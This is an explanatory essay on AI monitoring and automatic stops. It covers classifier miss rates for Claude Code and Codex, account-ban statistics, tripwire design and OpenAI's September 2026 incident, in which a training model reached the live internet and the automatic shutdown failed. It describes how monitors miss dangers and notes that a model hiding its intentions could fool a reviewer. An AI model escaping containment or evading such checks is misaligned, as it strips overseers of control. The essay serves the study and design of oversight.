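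Ranking puts the most serious flags at the top of the queue. If the top 2,000 flags included 80 of the 90 real dangers, 21 reviewers could read them all, and 4% of the flags they read would be real. The other ten dangers would be among the 8,090 flags that nobody reads. Checking a random sample of those would show if the ranking were badly wrong, but would rarely find any of the ten.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast automated check followed by a slower one that re-examines only the actions the first one flagged. The fast check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check, which reasons about each flagged action before deciding, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The slower check has no information that the fast one lacks.

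Managers can also add fake dangerous cases to the queue. Airports do this by projecting pictures of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. If one flag in 200 were a test, the reviewers in the example would get about 350 tests a week, enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about 4 percentage points. The tests also give reviewers a reason to keep looking. Somebody must withdraw each test before it leads to a real suspension or a call to the police.

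Some rules should be removed, such as one that has produced 1,000 flags without identifying a real danger. Its precision is probably below 0.3%, by the 3/n estimate used in audit sampling. A rule meant to detect a rare catastrophe can stay if it hardly ever fires, because it takes up almost no time. Its owner can check that it still works by testing it on planted cases.

Each of these remedies except the test alerts can let some extra dangers through, but may still be worthwhile. OpenAI let its code-reviewing agent catch a modestly smaller share of faults in order to reduce false alarms, because people bypass a slow or noisy system.

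### Classifiers that approve an agent's actions

A company can reduce the load much further by letting a classifier decide, so a person sees only the cases it can't settle. Anthropic made this the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it.

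In one illustration, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 need review. A reviewer approves 713 and refuses seven. After four of the refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. This interrupts the user three times instead of 720.

| System | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first published test | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 17% of 52 real cases |
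| Claude Code, August 2026 | Not part of the test | 11% of 1,053 planted commands |
| Codex | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox | 9.7% of synthetic cases where the agent overstepped |

Readers can't use these rates to rank the products, because each company wrote its own test. The Codex figure of 0.9% also includes correct refusals. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 cases, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Still, it may be the most informative number in the table, since the cases came from real work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

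If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% has a precision of about 2%. That would be much too low for an account ban, but a block here does very little harm because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job. By the threshold rule used for fraud holds, a 2% chance of danger is more than enough to justify making the agent retry.

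In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier caught more dangerous commands than the people it replaces. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that it had allowed. Having a tester check the classifier's approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also reports on real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences between the users who chose each one.

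Anthropic has an interest in these results, since interruptions make its product less attractive. It concedes that someone who carefully checks every action might be worse off with the classifier, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Outside testing was consistent with its own. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

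Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer is not a guarantee. It receives only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't judge what happens inside, and a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless.

### Account bans and reversals

A ban is a much stronger response than a blocked command, and Anthropic now imposes millions of bans. The table combines data from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), its update for the second half of that year, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

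| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals of bans about 25-fold. Detection may have become less accurate, or reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The mix of bans may also have changed. The totals combine bans on people in unsupported countries with bans on people who misuse the models.

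As with watchlist complaints, the overturn rate is not the error rate. There were 42,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026 if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and about 1.2 million if users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did. Many of the banned accounts were probably registered in bulk and easy to replace, which would put the true number nearer the low end. Anthropic could narrow the range with little work by re-examining a random sample of 1,000 bans. If 10% were wrong, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points.

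### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The attacker's mother and 11-year-old half-brother were killed first, then five students and a teacher at a school. The attacker also died.

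OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to a lawsuit on behalf of an injured 12-year-old, quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), automated systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken its rules and whether to tell the police. It said they decided to ban the account but not to report it, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

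So the monitor worked, and a person read the flag. If there was a failure, it was in the choice of response. A ban protects a company's service from a user but doesn't protect anyone else from that user. It may not even keep the user off the service. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that this user had another account.

OpenAI's decision depended largely on the word "imminent." The attack came eight months later, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June, but a rule that requires imminence will miss anyone who plans slowly.

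Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI said its revised policy would have sent the content to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). O'Leary, an OpenAI executive, said the company would refer the June account if it discovered the account today. That is easier to say in hindsight, and nobody can show that a referral would have prevented the attack.

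A lower bar for referral creates the same review-load problem for the police. Suppose a service finds 20,000 accounts a year with violent content, and five belong to people who will attack someone. If it reports every account, the police get 4,000 reports for each attacker. If careful reviewers pick out 1,000 accounts that include three of the five attackers, the police get about 333 reports for each of those three, but the other two go unreported.

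Most of the 1,000 would be novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress, and sending armed officers to their homes could seriously harm some of them. But before deciding whether to visit, the police could compare the name with what they already know, such as earlier threats or access to guns, and do nothing more if they find nothing. This response does little harm to an innocent person, so it justifies reporting people on much weaker evidence than "credible and imminent planning".

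### Designing a tripwire

A tripwire acts without a reviewer weighing the evidence, so its designer has to decide more in advance. The condition should be something that a machine can measure and that rarely happens innocently. "The agent is behaving suspiciously" is a poor condition. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI trains its frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This condition is better because the model should have no connection, so almost any detection means something has gone wrong.

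Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If errors were independent, a classifier with a 0.4% false alarm rate would block three harmless actions in a row only about once in 16 million tries. The errors aren't quite independent, because an agent often tries something similar after a command is blocked. An agent that takes 5,000 harmless actions will have 20 of them blocked on average, so a session limit of 20 that suits an afternoon's work will stop many legitimate jobs that last for weeks. A limit on the rate of blocks would handle long jobs better.

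Someone also has to decide who may restart the system. The agent shouldn't be allowed to, nor should an engineer whose deadline the stop has put at risk. A timer may be enough to lift a mild restriction, but after a serious stop, the person who restarts the system should record what caused the alarm and why it is safe to continue.

A stop can do damage by leaving a job half done. Suppose an agent is moving customer records and deletes each batch from the old database before writing it to the new one. If a tripwire halts it between those steps, the batch is lost. The agent should write and check the new copy before deleting anything, so that a halt at any moment leaves at least one good copy. This matters most when nobody is watching, as when Claude Code reaches its limit in a session without a user and ends the process.

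A tripwire may not trigger for years, so its operator has to set it off on purpose to know that it works. If a fault appears at a random time, an annual test leaves it undiscovered for six months on average, and a monthly test for about two weeks. The operator also needs to revise the condition that triggers it after every false stop and every missed danger.

### China's stock-market circuit breaker

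People may change their behaviour when they see that an automatic stop is about to trigger. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices fall or rise too far. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, which was supposed to give investors time to calm down. A 7% move closed the market for the day.

The index fell 5% that afternoon. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% within a few minutes. On 7 January the same thing happened so quickly that the market was open for less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

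The speed of the second falls suggests that the breaker made the selling worse. An investor who wants to sell and sees the index down 5% knows that a fall of another two points will halt trading until the next day, so selling immediately is safest. Economists call this the magnet effect, and the Chinese regulator acknowledged it when suspending the rule. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile as they approach the limit, which raises the chance of a halt.

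But investors had other reasons to sell. The currency was weakening, a factory survey was disappointing, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Prices also kept falling after the breaker was removed, and the index ended January down about 21%. The regulator said the rule was not the main cause of the slump. American exchanges halt trading at falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, and did so four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and financial firms later concluded that those halts calmed the market without doing harm.

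The breaker probably sped up the selling on both days without causing the wider decline. Two days are too few to measure how large its effect was. Comparison with the American breaker suggests that the narrow gap between the Chinese limits was a large part of the problem, because once the market was down 5%, the closure was so near that waiting to sell looked foolish.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

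On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached a public chatbot on the internet, although it was supposed to work only with a stored copy of the web. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed to end the run, which continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

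OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes its explanation that its safety case, the written argument for why the work was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". That is a good reason for such a wide stop, because other runs relied on the same assumption and halting only the one that had gone wrong could have left them exposed.

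OpenAI decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further adversarial testing. Work resumed on 1 October. The company decided not to continue training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead. A saved copy would have let it restart training where it left off, but would also have kept whatever the model had learned up to then.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built for stopping jobs. The system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and it halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's strongest models also continually test the containment.

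The 35 seconds start when a person or a rule decides to stop the job. In September, the model could have been running for up to 15 minutes before the alert. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, and the manual stop came 150 minutes after that, for a total of up to 168 minutes. Stopping the job within 35 seconds of the acknowledgement would have cut the total to less than 19 minutes. Cutting the 35 seconds to five would have saved only another 30 seconds, while an alert after one minute instead of 15 would have saved up to 14 minutes.

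### What false and late stops cost

Suppose a training job uses 10,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each. A false stop that takes four hours to investigate wastes $120,000. If stopping a real escape avoids a loss of $50 million on average, a stop is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real escape is above about 0.24%. That favours a sensitive tripwire. But a tripwire that gave a false alarm every day would waste about $44 million a year, keep the job idle for a sixth of the time, and lead engineers to look for ways to switch it off.

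The $50 million is a guess, and so is any figure for the cost of a late stop. In September the model contacted a chatbot, which may have done no harm. In the same two and a half hours, a model that had got into another company's systems could have copied or deleted a great deal. An operator can measure false stops from its own records but has to imagine most of the late ones, so it can easily give the false ones too much weight.

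OpenAI designed Control Room to stop the models' output if Control Room itself goes down. This prevents a fault from leaving the models running with nobody able to halt them, but it also means a fault can halt every research job at once. With 100 jobs like the one above, each hour of an outage would waste $3 million. OpenAI can accept that because a research job loses little except time and money while it waits. A hospital using an agent to pass urgent test results to doctors could not copy the design unless staff were ready to take over the moment the agent stopped.
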